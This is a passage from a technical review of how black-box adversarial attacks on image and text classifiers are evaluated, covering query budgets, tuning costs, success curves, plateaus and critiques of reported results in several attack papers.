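On the ordinary network, smooth enlargement does better than blocks at 1,000 queries but worse at 10,000. On the hardened network, blocks do better throughout. An attacker who does not know which kind of network the service uses therefore cannot tell which version to use for a short attack. Both versions take almost the same time to run, so running time is not a reason to prefer either.

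The targeted one-query version of Willmott and colleagues' attack took so long on ImageNet that they tested it on only one target label, "ocarina". It reached a success rate of 21% after 40 million queries, while the two-query version reached 44% for the same label with 4 million. Limiting each picture to one query made the attack harder to spot but increased the total number of queries tenfold.

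### What tuning costs

The queries spent on tuning are easy to estimate:

tuning queries = settings tried × pictures per setting × average queries per picture

The average has to include failures, which usually run to the limit. In the CIFAR-10 test of Moon and colleagues, Bandits averaged 1,877 queries on the 38.6% of pictures where it succeeded, with a limit of 20,000. Including failures, the average is about 13,000 queries per picture, so the final test on 1,000 pictures took about 13 million. The paper does not give the number of pictures used for tuning, but if each of the 135 combinations had run on 100 pictures at the same average, tuning would have taken about 176 million queries. Tuning would have taken fewer queries than the final test only if each combination had run on seven pictures or fewer.

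For DACES, the tuning schedule gives a firmer estimate. Each setting ran on 200 pictures for each of four networks, or 800 attacks.

| Query limit per attack | Trials | Queries if each trial runs to its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 612 | 49 | 24 million |
| 4,285 | 18 | 62 million |
| 30,000 | 4 | 96 million |
| Total | 71 | 182 million |

This is as many queries as about 6,000 full attacks would use. Running all 63 distinct settings to 30,000 queries would have taken 1.5 billion, so the small early trials saved almost 90%. The saving relies on the assumption that settings that do well after 612 queries also do well after 30,000, but the comparison of smooth and block enlargement shows that the ranking can change as the number of queries grows.

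Tuning reduces the total number of queries only if enough attacks use the result. Testing the ten values of p for Square Attack on 1,000 pictures, at roughly 100 queries per picture for each value, would take about a million queries. Moving from the worst value to the best saves at most 67 queries per picture, so the savings would match the queries used for tuning only after about 15,000 pictures. A test on 50 pictures would take 50,000 queries, which the savings would match after about 750 pictures, but a test that small might lead to the wrong choice. Tuning p makes no sense for someone attacking a single picture on a paid service, and Andriushchenko and colleagues call even an approximate grid search prohibitively expensive in the black-box setting.

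### Tuning on the target or on a stand-in

Attackers can tune on a stand-in model that they run themselves, then use the resulting settings on the real target. The tuning queries take computing time but incur no fees, and the target's owner never sees them. However, the settings may not work well on the target.

The evidence on whether settings carry over to other networks and datasets is mixed. Duwe and colleagues ran DACES with the same ImageNet settings on three hardened networks, which were apparently not among the four used for tuning. Averaged over all budgets, DACES had the best results of the five attacks on two of these networks and came third on the other. For CIFAR-100, they changed only the step size, which they cut to a tenth because they expected those networks to be less robust. HopSkipJump beat DACES on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks, but the images are also much smaller,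 so the weaker result may have causes other than the settings. The thousandfold difference in the Bandits learning rate is clearer evidence against copying settings from one network and dataset to another.

A company testing its own classifier has good reason to tune the attack on that classifier, because it can easily make many queries and wants the strongest attack it can find. The tuned attack's query count is then the number of queries needed by an attacker who already knows the best settings. To estimate the number for an attacker who doesn't know them, the company has to include the tuning queries in the count or tune on a stand-in classifier.

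The pictures used for tuning should not be used to measure the final success rate. Suppose 135 settings all have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on its own random sample of 100 pictures. The best will show a success rate of about 63% by luck alone. Testing the chosen setting on 100 new pictures removes this error and adds less than 1% to the number of attacks already run.

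## How success changes as the query budget grows

A success rate describes an attack at a single query budget. With twice as many queries, the same attack might break many more inputs or none at all. The success curve covers every budget at once. Write Tᵢ for the first-success count of input i, and treat it as infinite if the attack never succeeds. For n inputs,

S(q) = (number of inputs with Tᵢ ≤ q) / n

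If an attack breaks 600 of 1,000 pictures within 1,000 queries, S(1,000) is 60%. A paper that reports only this rate gives one point on the curve. The attack may have broken all 600 pictures within the first 50 queries and none after that, or it may still have been breaking another picture every few queries when the budget ran out. Another 1,000 queries would probably break few more pictures in the first case and many more in the second.

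The success rate S(q) cannot fall as the query budget q grows, because an image attacked successfully within 500 queries also counts as a success at 750. One logged run per input usually gives the whole curve up to that run's budget, but attacks whose search schedule depends on the budget, such as Square Attack with its shrinking squares, need a separate run for each budget.

For a minimum-distance attack, success also depends on a distance threshold ε. S(q, ε) is the share of inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial image within distance ε of the original using at most q queries. Fixing q and varying ε gives the ASR(ε) of the first section, and fixing ε and varying q gives the success curve.

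### From median distances to success rates

Chen and colleagues report median distances at three budgets for HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and Opt Attack, a label-only attack that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. These are the medians for untargeted ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
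| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

An attack succeeds on half the pictures when the threshold equals its median distance, so an attack with a median of 2.71 succeeds on more than half at a threshold of 3 and on fewer than half at a threshold of 1. The next table lists the attacks that succeed on more than half the pictures at each of four thresholds. On a standard ImageNet picture, a distance of 20 corresponds to a typical change of 13 brightness levels out of 255 per value, and a distance of 3 to about two levels.

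| Threshold | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, Opt | All three |
| 10 | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | All three |
| 3 | None | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, Boundary |
| 1 | None | None | HopSkipJump |

On ImageNet, Opt Attack is well ahead of the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but well behind it at 20,000, and a similar reversal appears on other datasets. Chen and colleagues compared the two using targeted and untargeted attacks on six classifiers. Opt Attack had the smaller median ℓ2 distance in ten of the twelve comparisons at 5,000 queries, but the Boundary Attack had the smaller median in all twelve at 20,000.

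HopSkipJump leads at all three budgets, but its lead varies. On ImageNet, the Boundary Attack's median is 3.8 times as large as HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries, 14 times at 5,000 and 3.2 times at 20,000. On handwritten digits, HopSkipJump's untargeted median is 2.46 at 1,000 queries, compared with 6.14 for the Boundary Attack, but at 20,000 the medians are 1.48 and 1.50. A test at only the largest budget would therefore suggest that the two attacks are about equally good on digits.

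Attacks can also be compared by how many queries each needs to reach a given success rate. On CIFAR-10, with no pixel value allowed to change by more than 8 levels out of 255, HopSkipJump succeeded on around 70% of pictures with 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate. This roughly twentyfold difference is specific to that success rate and that bound.

### What a cap does to an average

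Suppose an attack is run on ten inputs. Nine would first succeed after 20, 50, 80, 150, 300, 700, 1,500, 4,000 and 9,000 queries, and the tenth would never succeed. With a cap of 1,000 queries, the attack breaks six inputs and the average over successes is 217. With a cap of 5,000, it breaks eight and the average is 850. The first six inputs take exactly as many queries as before, but the average roughly quadruples because the higher cap adds two slow successes.

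The table compares several ways of summarising the same ten inputs.

| Summary | Cap 1,000 | Cap 5,000 | Cap 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Mean over successes | 217 | 850 | 1,756 |
| Median over successes | 115 | 225 | 300 |
| Median over all inputs | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Mean with failures counted at the cap | 530 | 1,680 | 2,580 |
| Area under the curve, as a share of the maximum | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

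The median over successes also rises with the cap, but less than the mean does. The median over all inputs, which ranks each failure behind every success, stays at 500 for any cap of 700 or more. It can be calculated only if the attack breaks more than half the inputs, so with a cap of 200 it could only be reported as "more than 200". It also doesn't show how many queries the slow half of the inputs need, and would still be 500 if the attack could never break the last four.

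Counting each failure at the cap keeps the hard inputs in the average, but it also makes the result depend directly on the cap. Suwandi and Yin (2026) use this rule in *GRAPE* to test a score-based attack. GRAPE fits a statistical model to the scores returned so far and uses it to predict how the score will change in each direction. Earlier attacks of this kind choose the direction most likely to lower the correct label's lead. GRAPE also accounts for how far the lead is likely to drop. In one of their examples, two directions are both 97.7% likely to lower the lead, but the expected drop is 2.05 for one and 0.21 for the other.

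On handwritten digits, with a cap of 2,000 queries, random search averaged 1,971 queries and GRAPE 216, a ratio of 9.1. Under the stated rule, no rival can average more than 2,000 queries, so the ratio cannot exceed 9.3. If the cap were 4,000, a rival that failed every time would have a ratio of 18.5 instead of 9.3. The ratio for random search therefore mostly reflects the cap, yet Suwandi and Yin include it in the 5.4-fold average speedup they report. The closest rival's ratio of 3.3 is more informative because its average of 719 queries is far below the cap.

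The standard deviation reported for random search, 498, is also inconsistent with the average of 1,971 and the cap of 2,000. Numbers between 0 and 2,000 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 250, so either some runs went past the cap or one of the figures is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues measure how hard a classifier is to attack by dividing the average query count by the success rate. Failures raise this score, but it still depends on the query cap. If the average covers only successful attacks, the score for the ten inputs is 361 with a cap of 1,000 and 1,063 with a cap of 5,000, so the same classifier looks about three times as hard to attack under the higher cap.

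The area under the success curve rewards an attack for succeeding early as well as often. Dividing it by the cap B gives a share of the maximum, which is reached when an attack breaks every input at once. This share equals

1 − (mean with failures counted at B) / B

so for a given cap the area and that mean contain the same information. With a cap of 5,000, four fifths of the area's width lies between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and differences in the first few hundred hardly count. Plotting q on a logarithmic scale gives every doubling of the budget the same weight, which suits comparisons that cover both small and large budgets.

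Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, deals with a similar problem. When a trial ends with some patients still alive, researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. An attack that reaches its cap gives the same kind of partial information: its first-success count is more than the cap. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate works through the successes in order:

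1 − S(q) = Π (1 − bⱼ / rⱼ)

Here bⱼ is the number of inputs that the attack breaks at the jth distinct success count, and rⱼ is the number still under attack just before it. The product runs over all success counts up to q. If every run has the same cap, the result is the ordinary success curve. The method is useful when some runs end early, for example because a machine crashes.

Suppose the cap is 5,000 queries and the run that would have succeeded at 4,000 crashes at 1,000. Counting it as a failure gives a success rate of 70% (7 of 10), and leaving it out gives 78% (7 of 9). Under the Kaplan–Meier method, 40% of inputs are still unbroken after the sixth success. Three runs are still under way when the next success comes at 1,500, so the unbroken share falls to 40% × 2/3, or 27%, which gives a success rate of 73%. This estimate assumes that the crash was unrelated to how hard the input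 was. A service that blocks accounts after many similar queries would violate that assumption, because hard inputs need more queries. The method also cannot estimate success beyond the largest cap, so with a cap of 5,000 it cannot distinguish an input that would take 9,000 queries from one that would never break.

### The first thousand queries

Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, tested label-only attacks at five small query budgets. They counted an attack as successful if the ℓ2 norm of its change to an image was at most 10% of the image's ℓ2 norm. The table shows the success rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against ResNet-18.

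| Queries | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | SQBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 38.4% |
| 250 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 52.1% |
| 500 | 4.0% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 66.1% |
| 750 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 32.1% | 60.5% | 82.0% |

HopSkipJump has the lowest success rate at 100 queries but passes Sign-OPT by 500. Park and colleagues also found that it overtook Sign-OPT between 250 and 500 queries on all four classifiers they tested. HopSkipJump's settings probably explain its slow start. With the usual 100 probes in the first iteration, it cannot finish that iteration within 100 queries, so its few successes must come from the starting image and the first boundary search. By 500 queries it has had time for about three iterations. Fewer initial probes might raise its success rate at small budgets but would make its steps less accurate.

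SQBA, their own attack, gets its early lead from a second network that the attacker already has. It uses that network's gradients to choose the first directions, and switches to probes like HopSkipJump's when those directions stop helping. SQBA's curve starts high partly because work on the second network does not count as queries, while the other three attacks in the table have to use queries to get the same kind of information.

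Some of the reported success rates fall as the budget rises. On the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, the Boundary Attack's rate falls from 6.8% at 500 queries to 6.2% at 750, then rises to 9.0% at 1,000. A true S(q) cannot fall as q grows. Each budget probably had its own run, with new random choices. The drop of 0.6 percentage points is six pictures out of 1,000, which chance could easily produce.

The success rate can also fall with more rounds if the researcher tests only the last picture of each run. Zheng and colleagues studied attacks that build the whole adversarial example on a substitute model, and found that extra rounds worsened the results of several that use momentum, because the accumulated gradients carried the search too far. Recording the first success avoids the problem but requires a query after every round.

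*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) presents Bayes attack, a label-only attack designed for budgets of up to 1,000 queries. It keeps the perturbation within a fixed bound and stops at the first success. The attack fits a statistical model to the labels received so far and queries the point where the model predicts the most improvement, which steers it away from points it has already tried. To make this practical, it searches a space of at most 972 dimensions and expands each candidate to the size of the full picture.

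On ImageNet with ResNet-50, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries, the Bayes attack succeeded on 67.5% of pictures, with an average of 46 queries per success. Sign-OPT succeeded on 10.3%, with an average of 660, about 14 times as many. These averages leave out the failures, which were about a third of pictures for the Bayes attack and nine tenths for Sign-OPT. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the averages are 356 and 965, a ratio of 2.7, so the Bayes attack is still much better.

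The average of 46 also shows roughly how success grew with the budget. At most 46/500, or 9%, of the successes can have taken 500 queries or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. The attack had therefore succeeded on at least 61% of the pictures before query 500, and the second half of the budget added at most six percentage points. By contrast, in ℓ2 tests by Shukla and colleagues with the same budget, HopSkipJump averaged between 877 and 904 queries per success on ResNet-50. If these averages count queries up to the first success, most successes came near the end, and the success rate was still rising steeply when the budget ran out.

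Shukla and colleagues also compared the Bayes attack at 1,000 queries with other attacks at larger budgets, up to 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT needed five times as many queries to reach the Bayes attack's success rate. On digits, the other attacks did not match it even with 50 times as many queries. Shukla and colleagues add that existing attacks can get close to the Bayes attack's rate with 50,000 to 100,000 queries or more. Because the budgets differed, these results do not establish which attack is best when all of them have 50,000 queries.

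The Bayes attack itself might be impractical at that size. According to Suwandi and Yin, the exact computation for this kind of statistical model grows with the cube of the number of queries. A model fitted to 5,000 results takes about 125 times as much computation as one fitted to 1,000. A small query budget therefore suits such attacks because it limits running time as well as fees.

The success rate at even a single query budget can be hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues report a median distance of 9.75 for HopSkipJump after 1,000 queries per picture on ImageNet, which means the attack got within a distance of 10 on just over half their pictures. Shukla and colleagues report 14.8% for the same attack, distance, budget and type of network. Chen and colleagues used only 100 pictures, but the resulting margin of error, about ten percentage points, is far too small to explain the gap. The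 starting pictures, the version of the code or the exact network may have differed.

### Curves that rise late

The Boundary Attack can need thousands of queries before it makes much progress, so a test with a small budget can miss most of its effect. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, multiplying the budget by ten raised its success rate only from 2.9% to 4.5%. In Chen and colleagues' results for another CIFAR-10 network, the median distance fell from 2.78 at 1,000 queries to 2.34 at 5,000, then to 0.27 by 20,000.

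In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in attacks on text. These attacks replace words with synonyms until the classifier changes its label, and they count as successful only if they change fewer than 25% of the words. The tests included three label-only attacks and two score-based ones, a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm, which each improve a population of candidate texts at once.

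On film reviews, with a budget of 2,000 queries, the label-only attacks succeeded on 77.0% to 81.5% of texts. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 50.9% and the particle swarm on 60.3%, although both had access to the classifier's confidence scores. The success rates of these two attacks rose quickly with larger budgets but stayed below that of TextHacker, the new label-only attack.

Population size accounts for much of the delay. With 30 candidates, each generation uses so many queries that a budget of 2,000 allows only a few generations. At that budget, Yu and colleagues found that the genetic algorithm's success rate was 35.5% with 30 candidates and 88.2% with 4, compared with 81.5% for TextHacker. The smaller population changed more words, 9.4% on average instead of 3.4%, but all changes within the 25% threshold count equally as successes. A stricter threshold would favour the larger population,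 so the best population size depends on the threshold as well as the budget.

Whether a budget is small also depends on the length of the input. In another test, the attacks had to change a classifier's judgement of how two short sentences are related. With 500 queries, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 67.2% of the pairs in one dataset and the particle swarm on 70.7%, about the same as TextHacker's 70.3%. Short sentences have fewer words to replace, so a few generations can cover much of the search space.

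Suwandi and Yin allowed up to 4,000 queries per attack on CIFAR-10 when they measured average query counts, but their success curves stop at 2,000. Three of the attacks they compared with GRAPE averaged more than 2,000 queries, so the curves probably miss a large part of those attacks' progress. The curves also use only 50 pictures per dataset, so one picture changes the success rate by two percentage points. A rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so small gaps between curves are weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

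### Plateaus

A success curve can level off below 100% for several reasons, which can't be told apart from the success rate alone. The attack may be progressing too slowly for the budget, which calls for a larger budget. The search may be stuck even though an adversarial image exists within the bound, which calls for a different search because more queries of the same kind will not help. Or there may be no adversarial image within the bound, in which case the classifier resists every attack on those inputs.

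A flat stretch is weak evidence on its own. It helps to ask what share of the remaining inputs the attack breaks each time the budget doubles. For the ten invented inputs:

| Queries | Unbroken at the start | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|
| 501 to 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 4,001 to 8,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 8,001 to 16,000 | 2 | 1 |

After 1,000 queries, the attack still breaks a fifth to a third of the remaining inputs with each doubling of the budget, although the curve seems to flatten on an ordinary plot. Then one doubling brings no new successes and the next brings one more. So few inputs remain by this point that a doubling without a success is very weak evidence of a plateau, whereas it would be good evidence if 200 remained.

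Raising the query cap may produce more successes, but each additional one can take many more queries. In the example, raising the cap from 1,000 to 5,000 lets the attack succeed on two more inputs and takes 11,500 extra queries, or 5,750 per input. The first six successes took an average of 883 queries each, including those used on failures.

The progress of individual attacks can show earlier than the success rate whether more queries would help. For example, a minimum-distance attack may have reached a distance of 4 when the threshold for success is 3. If the distance fell from 12 to 4 over the last few thousand queries, the attack has probably run out of budget. If it stayed at 4 throughout those queries, the attack is probably stuck or close to the smallest distance possible. For a score-based attack, a similar check is whether the correct label's lead over the other labels is still shrinking.

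In Chen and colleagues' tests, raising the budget from 5,000 to 20,000 queries reduced HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance for untargeted attacks by only 11% on handwritten digits, from 1.67 to 1.48, but by 63% on ImageNet, from 2.30 to 0.84. They note that the attack had still not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. Failures on ImageNet at 25,000 queries are therefore often due to the limited budget, whereas a larger budget would probably change less on digits.

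For targeted attacks on ImageNet, the median was still falling too, from 38.79 to 10.95, so the budget was too small for many pictures. Some attacks may also have been stuck because of a bad starting picture, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The median cannot distinguish these two cases, because it can keep falling while a minority of attacks make no progress.

The Bayes attack comes much closer to a true plateau, with at least 61% of pictures broken by query 500 and 67.5% at the end. Other tests by Shukla and colleagues indicate what sets its height. They ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks on the same network, each with 1,000 queries:

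| Bound | Patterns that make up the change | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Smooth waves | 20.1% | 64 |
| 10 | Smooth waves | 37.2% | 64 |
| 20 | Smooth waves | 66.7% | 55 |
| 20 | Random noise | 33.3% | 48 |

The average query counts are all far below the budget, so each curve must have been nearly flat by the end. Loosening the bound from 5 to 20 more than tripled the success rate, and replacing the smooth patterns with random ones halved it. Suitable changes existed for the 33.4% of pictures that only the smooth patterns could account for, but the search through random patterns rarely found them. A larger budget would probably have helped much less than choosing better patterns.

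Zheng and colleagues studied which pictures cause such plateaus. They plotted the number of queries each attack needed for each picture, sorted from easiest to hardest, which gives a success curve with its axes swapped. For label-only attacks, they counted anything above 10,000 queries as a failure. No attack succeeded on some pictures, and others took a very large number of queries. Both kinds tended to lie far from the decision boundary. If the nearest boundary is further away than the perturbation bound, no attack can succeed on that picture, whatever its query budget. Their evidence comes from two-dimensional slices through a space of about 150,000 dimensions, so a closer boundary could exist outside those slices.

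In their plots, Zheng and colleagues also left out failed starts for label-only attacks but recorded them as zero queries for score-based ones. Anyone computing S(q) from the score-based plot would have to remove the zeros first to avoid counting those pictures as instant successes.

When a black-box attack fails, a white-box attack can help show whether the search failed or the classifier is resistant. If the white-box attack finds an adversarial image within the same perturbation bound, then such an image exists, and the black-box attack failed because it had too few queries or because of how it searches. Zheng and colleagues discuss images that a white-box attack breaks but a score-based attack does not. They attribute the difference to the white-box attack's use of the exact gradient, which the score-based attack can only estimate.

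A white-box attack's success rate can underestimate what a black-box attack can achieve. On a hardened digit classifier, at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of pictures with 50,000 queries, while a standard white-box attack succeeded on 7.4%. Still, two very different attacks both failed on about nine pictures in ten, which is fair evidence that a larger query budget would not have fooled the classifier on most of those pictures.

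Restarts can help show whether an attack failed because it ran out of queries or because its search got stuck, without access to the model's internals. Suppose 40 pictures remain unbroken after 5,000 queries. The researcher continues the attack on a random 20 of them and restarts it from new starting points on the other 20, using another 5,000 queries in both cases. If continuing breaks ten pictures and restarting breaks two, the original runs mostly needed more queries. If the results are reversed, many of the searches were stuck. If neither breaks any, the bound may be too tight for those pictures, or the attack may have a weakness that new starting points do not fix, such as the random patterns in the Bayes test.

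Suwandi and Yin acknowledge that GRAPE, which searches only near its current position, can get trapped after a poor start. They mention restarts as one way out, but point out that these need their own share of the query budget. Five runs of 400 queries use as many as one run of 2,000, and they are the better choice only if most successful runs succeed early, which can be checked on the success curve of a single run. Suppose a single run succeeds on 40% of images within 400 queries and on 60% within 2,000. If each new start had an independent 40% chance on every image, five short runs would succeed on 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of the images. If every start succeeded on the same 40% of images, five short runs would still succeed on only 40%, and the single long run would be better.

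## How settings change the ranking of attacks and the apparent strength of defences

*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) compares a new attack, CAC, with HopSkipJump and several others. It lists HopSkipJump's settings as 100 iterations and 100 probes per gradient estimate. A full run at those settings makes about 67,000 probes, but the budget on ImageNet was 500 queries. The number of probes grows with each iteration, so the first three iterations use 414 in total and the fourth needs another 200. The budget therefore runs out in the fourth iteration, and a cap of 4 iterations would give the same result as the cap of 100.

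CAC instead trains a small network to imitate the target, starting from the target's labels for 300 pictures. It then computes adversarial examples on the small network, tries them on the target, and retrains the small network on the ones that fail.

### Checking the query counts

The reported counts don't fit the stated rules. Chistyakova and Pautov say they let every attack except their own finish the iteration in which it passes the budget. A complete fourth iteration would take HopSkipJump past 614 queries, yet its averages on ImageNet lie between 500.0 and 500.3. Most likely, a counter stopped the attack as soon as it reached the limit. At the usual library threshold for boundary searches, the start, three complete iterations and the fourth boundary search take about 494 queries. That leaves about six queries for the fourth iteration's 200 probes, so HopSkipJump probably took only three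 steps.

Other attacks exceeded the nominal budget. Sign-OPT averaged 548 and 557 queries on the two ImageNet classifiers, and GeoDA averaged 604 in one CIFAR-10 test, about a fifth more than HopSkipJump under the same budget. CAC averaged 291 queries in total on one CIFAR-10 classifier, although it is supposed to start with 300 labelled pictures. Either it used a smaller starting set there or some queries weren't counted.

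The table gives the label-only results on ImageNet with ResNet-50, from 100 pictures.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average ℓ2 distance | Average ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | 100% | 488 | 35.1 | 0.153 |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | 100% | 500 | 48.8 | 0.539 |
| Sign-OPT | 100% | 548 | 48.0 | 0.551 |
| GeoDA | 100% | 525 | 49.7 | 0.180 |

Every attack has a 100% success rate because any wrong label counted, so the attacks differ only in distance. The gap between CAC and HopSkipJump in ℓ2 distance is about four times its standard error, too large to be explained by the choice of pictures. But both distances are large, corresponding to typical changes of 23 and 32 brightness levels out of 255 per value. In Chen and colleagues' tests on another ImageNet network, HopSkipJump's median distance was below 10 by 1,000 queries and still falling, so a test at 500 queries stops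 the attack soon after it begins to reduce the distance. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 and 300 queries, the two attacks were nearly tied, at 2.68 for CAC and 2.70 for HopSkipJump.

The comparison with Square Attack has a different problem. Square Attack changes almost every value by the full perturbation bound, so the bound largely determines its distance. The paper lists a bound of 32/255, or about 0.125, but reports an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.250 with no variation. CAC's average in the same test was 0.122. At the listed bound, the two attacks would have had nearly the same distance, though Square Attack's success rate of 98% might have fallen. Its average of exactly 500 queries appears to be the query budget, which is odd because Square Attack normally stops at its first success.

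### For and against a common low budget

Comparing attacks at a common budget of 500 queries shows which one gets closest to the original input when an attacker can make only 500 queries. HopSkipJump's slow start is a weakness for such an attacker, and a comparison at 25,000 queries would hide it.

HopSkipJump's usual setting of 100 initial probes comes from tests with budgets far larger than 500 queries, whereas CAC's designers could choose its settings with that budget in mind. At 500 queries, HopSkipJump's first estimate alone uses a fifth of the budget. Starting with 25 probes would allow seven complete iterations instead of three, but each estimate would be half as accurate as the one at the same iteration of the usual schedule. Only a test could show whether this would help or hurt.

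The fairest test would be to tune every attack for 500 queries on separate pictures, then repeat the comparison at a few larger budgets. Without that, the results support only the claim that CAC got closer than HopSkipJump on ImageNet at 500 queries and these settings. The ranking also depends on the distance measure. On a vision transformer, ViT-B, an attack called PAR reached an average ℓ2 distance of 38.8 with 322 queries, while CAC reached 49.3 with 489. CAC did much better by ℓ∞ distance, at 0.165 against PAR's 0.889.

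### What the attacker has before the first query

CAC also needs a separate collection of pictures, which HopSkipJump does not. It draws 10,000 pictures from this collection and uses those closest to the picture under attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 black-box attacks and classifies them by whether the attacker can query the target, which outputs the target returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data.

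Suya and colleagues then re-examined a published comparison in which an attack called ODS-RGF beat Square Attack. Only ODS-RGF used surrogate networks, which are models the attacker can inspect and use in place of the target, and it had four of them. Suya and colleagues built a simple hybrid that first tries adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then runs Square Attack only on the images where these fail.

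| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after surrogate examples | Yes | 100% | 117 |

When given the same surrogates, the older attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF, so the original ranking had mostly reflected the benefit of using surrogates.

A comparison should also include attacks that need less information, because an attacker can always ignore part of the output. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targets that return only the top label and its score. With up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack succeeded in just over 30% of targeted attempts and beat the previous attack designed for that setting. SignFlip, which uses only the label, had a higher success rate at most query budgets.

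Shared benchmarks remove some of these differences by running many attacks on the same models and data. BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, covers 29 query-based attacks and 30 that rely on transfer from surrogate models. It tests targeted and untargeted attacks under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its rankings still depend on its limits, such as 10,000 queries for label-only attacks, so a different ranking at 500 queries would not contradict them.

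### Iterations, queries or running time

Transfer attacks search only on a surrogate model, and researchers usually compare them after a fixed number of iterations, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues object that an attacker has no reason to stop there if further iterations take little computation and raise the success rate.

In one test of targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM at 100 iterations. The order reversed when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of five pictures, because MIDI-FGSM completed about twice as many iterations in that time. With enough iterations, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and this still took less time than 40 iterations of a third attack, Admix-FGSM.

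They advise running transfer attacks until the success rate levels off and comparing them by running time. A researcher can easily tell when success levels off by checking every version of the picture on the target. A real attacker can't do this, and success on the surrogates is a poor indicator of success on the target. In their tests, success on the surrogates reached almost 100% straight away, while success on the target kept rising. Against one hardened target, success peaked after about ten iterations, although the attack continued to make progress on the surrogates. Choosing the best stopping point on the test pictures therefore overstates the attack's success, so a researcher should choose it on other pictures.

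The ranking of query-based attacks can also depend on whether they are compared by query count or computing time. Suya and colleagues compared the label-only Bayes attack of Shukla and colleagues with RayS, an earlier label-only attack missing from the Bayes attack's original tests. The Bayes attack had the higher success rate at small query budgets, but RayS did far better when measured by computing time on the attacker's machine, because the Bayes attack needs so much computation. An attacker who pays for queries would prefer the Bayes attack, and one with a free local copy of the model would prefer RayS.

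Suya and colleagues ran one experiment at a time on a single machine to keep other jobs from lengthening the measured running times. Other researchers will have used different machines, so it makes sense to report query counts as well as running times.

### Robust model or weak search

A low success rate can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack's search fell short. In Chistyakova and Pautov's tests, Square Attack succeeded on only 26% of ImageNet pictures against ViT-B with 500 queries, at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.250. CAC, with the same access to scores, fooled the classifier on every picture at an average distance of 0.144, with a standard deviation of 0.084. Given that average and standard deviation, at least 61% of CAC's adversarial pictures must have been within 0.250 of the originals. Adversarial examples therefore existed within that distance for most of the pictures,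 and Square Attack missed many of them, so its success rate alone makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and a hardened one. The tests used 5,000 ImageNet pictures and an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. Most attacks succeeded on more than 40% of pictures against the ordinary network, and the best on about 90%, but none reached 17% against the hardened network.

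They also compared these attacks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, most of which use the model's gradients. Square Attack is one of the four. The table gives success rates on four hardened networks under the same bound.

| Hardened network | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9% | 15.1% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% |

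Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 is low because hardening the network removed many adversarial examples and made the rest harder to find without gradients. AutoAttack also failed on 56% of the pictures, which is good evidence that the network is robust on them. On roughly another 28%, an adversarial example existed within the bound, but Square Attack did not find it.

Larger budgets made little difference for most attacks. On the hardened ResNet-50, five times as many iterations raised the success rate of MI-FGSM, a transfer attack, from 10.5% to 12.7%. For two attacks that combine surrogate models with queries, doubling the queries raised BASES's rate from 13.8% to 14.1% and TREMBA's from 32.7% to 37.8%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of doubling the queries negligible, which is fair for BASES but understates the gain for TREMBA.

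The TREMBA figures must come from a wider perturbation bound, since no attack exceeded a 17% success rate on that network at 4/255, but the results table does not give the bound. The paper also describes Square Attack's 79% success rate in one place as the result with a bound of 16/255 and twice the queries, and in another as the starting point of a fall to 16.06% on the hardened network. It is unclear whether the two rates in that comparison come from the same bound and budget.

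### A defence tested at 2,500 queries

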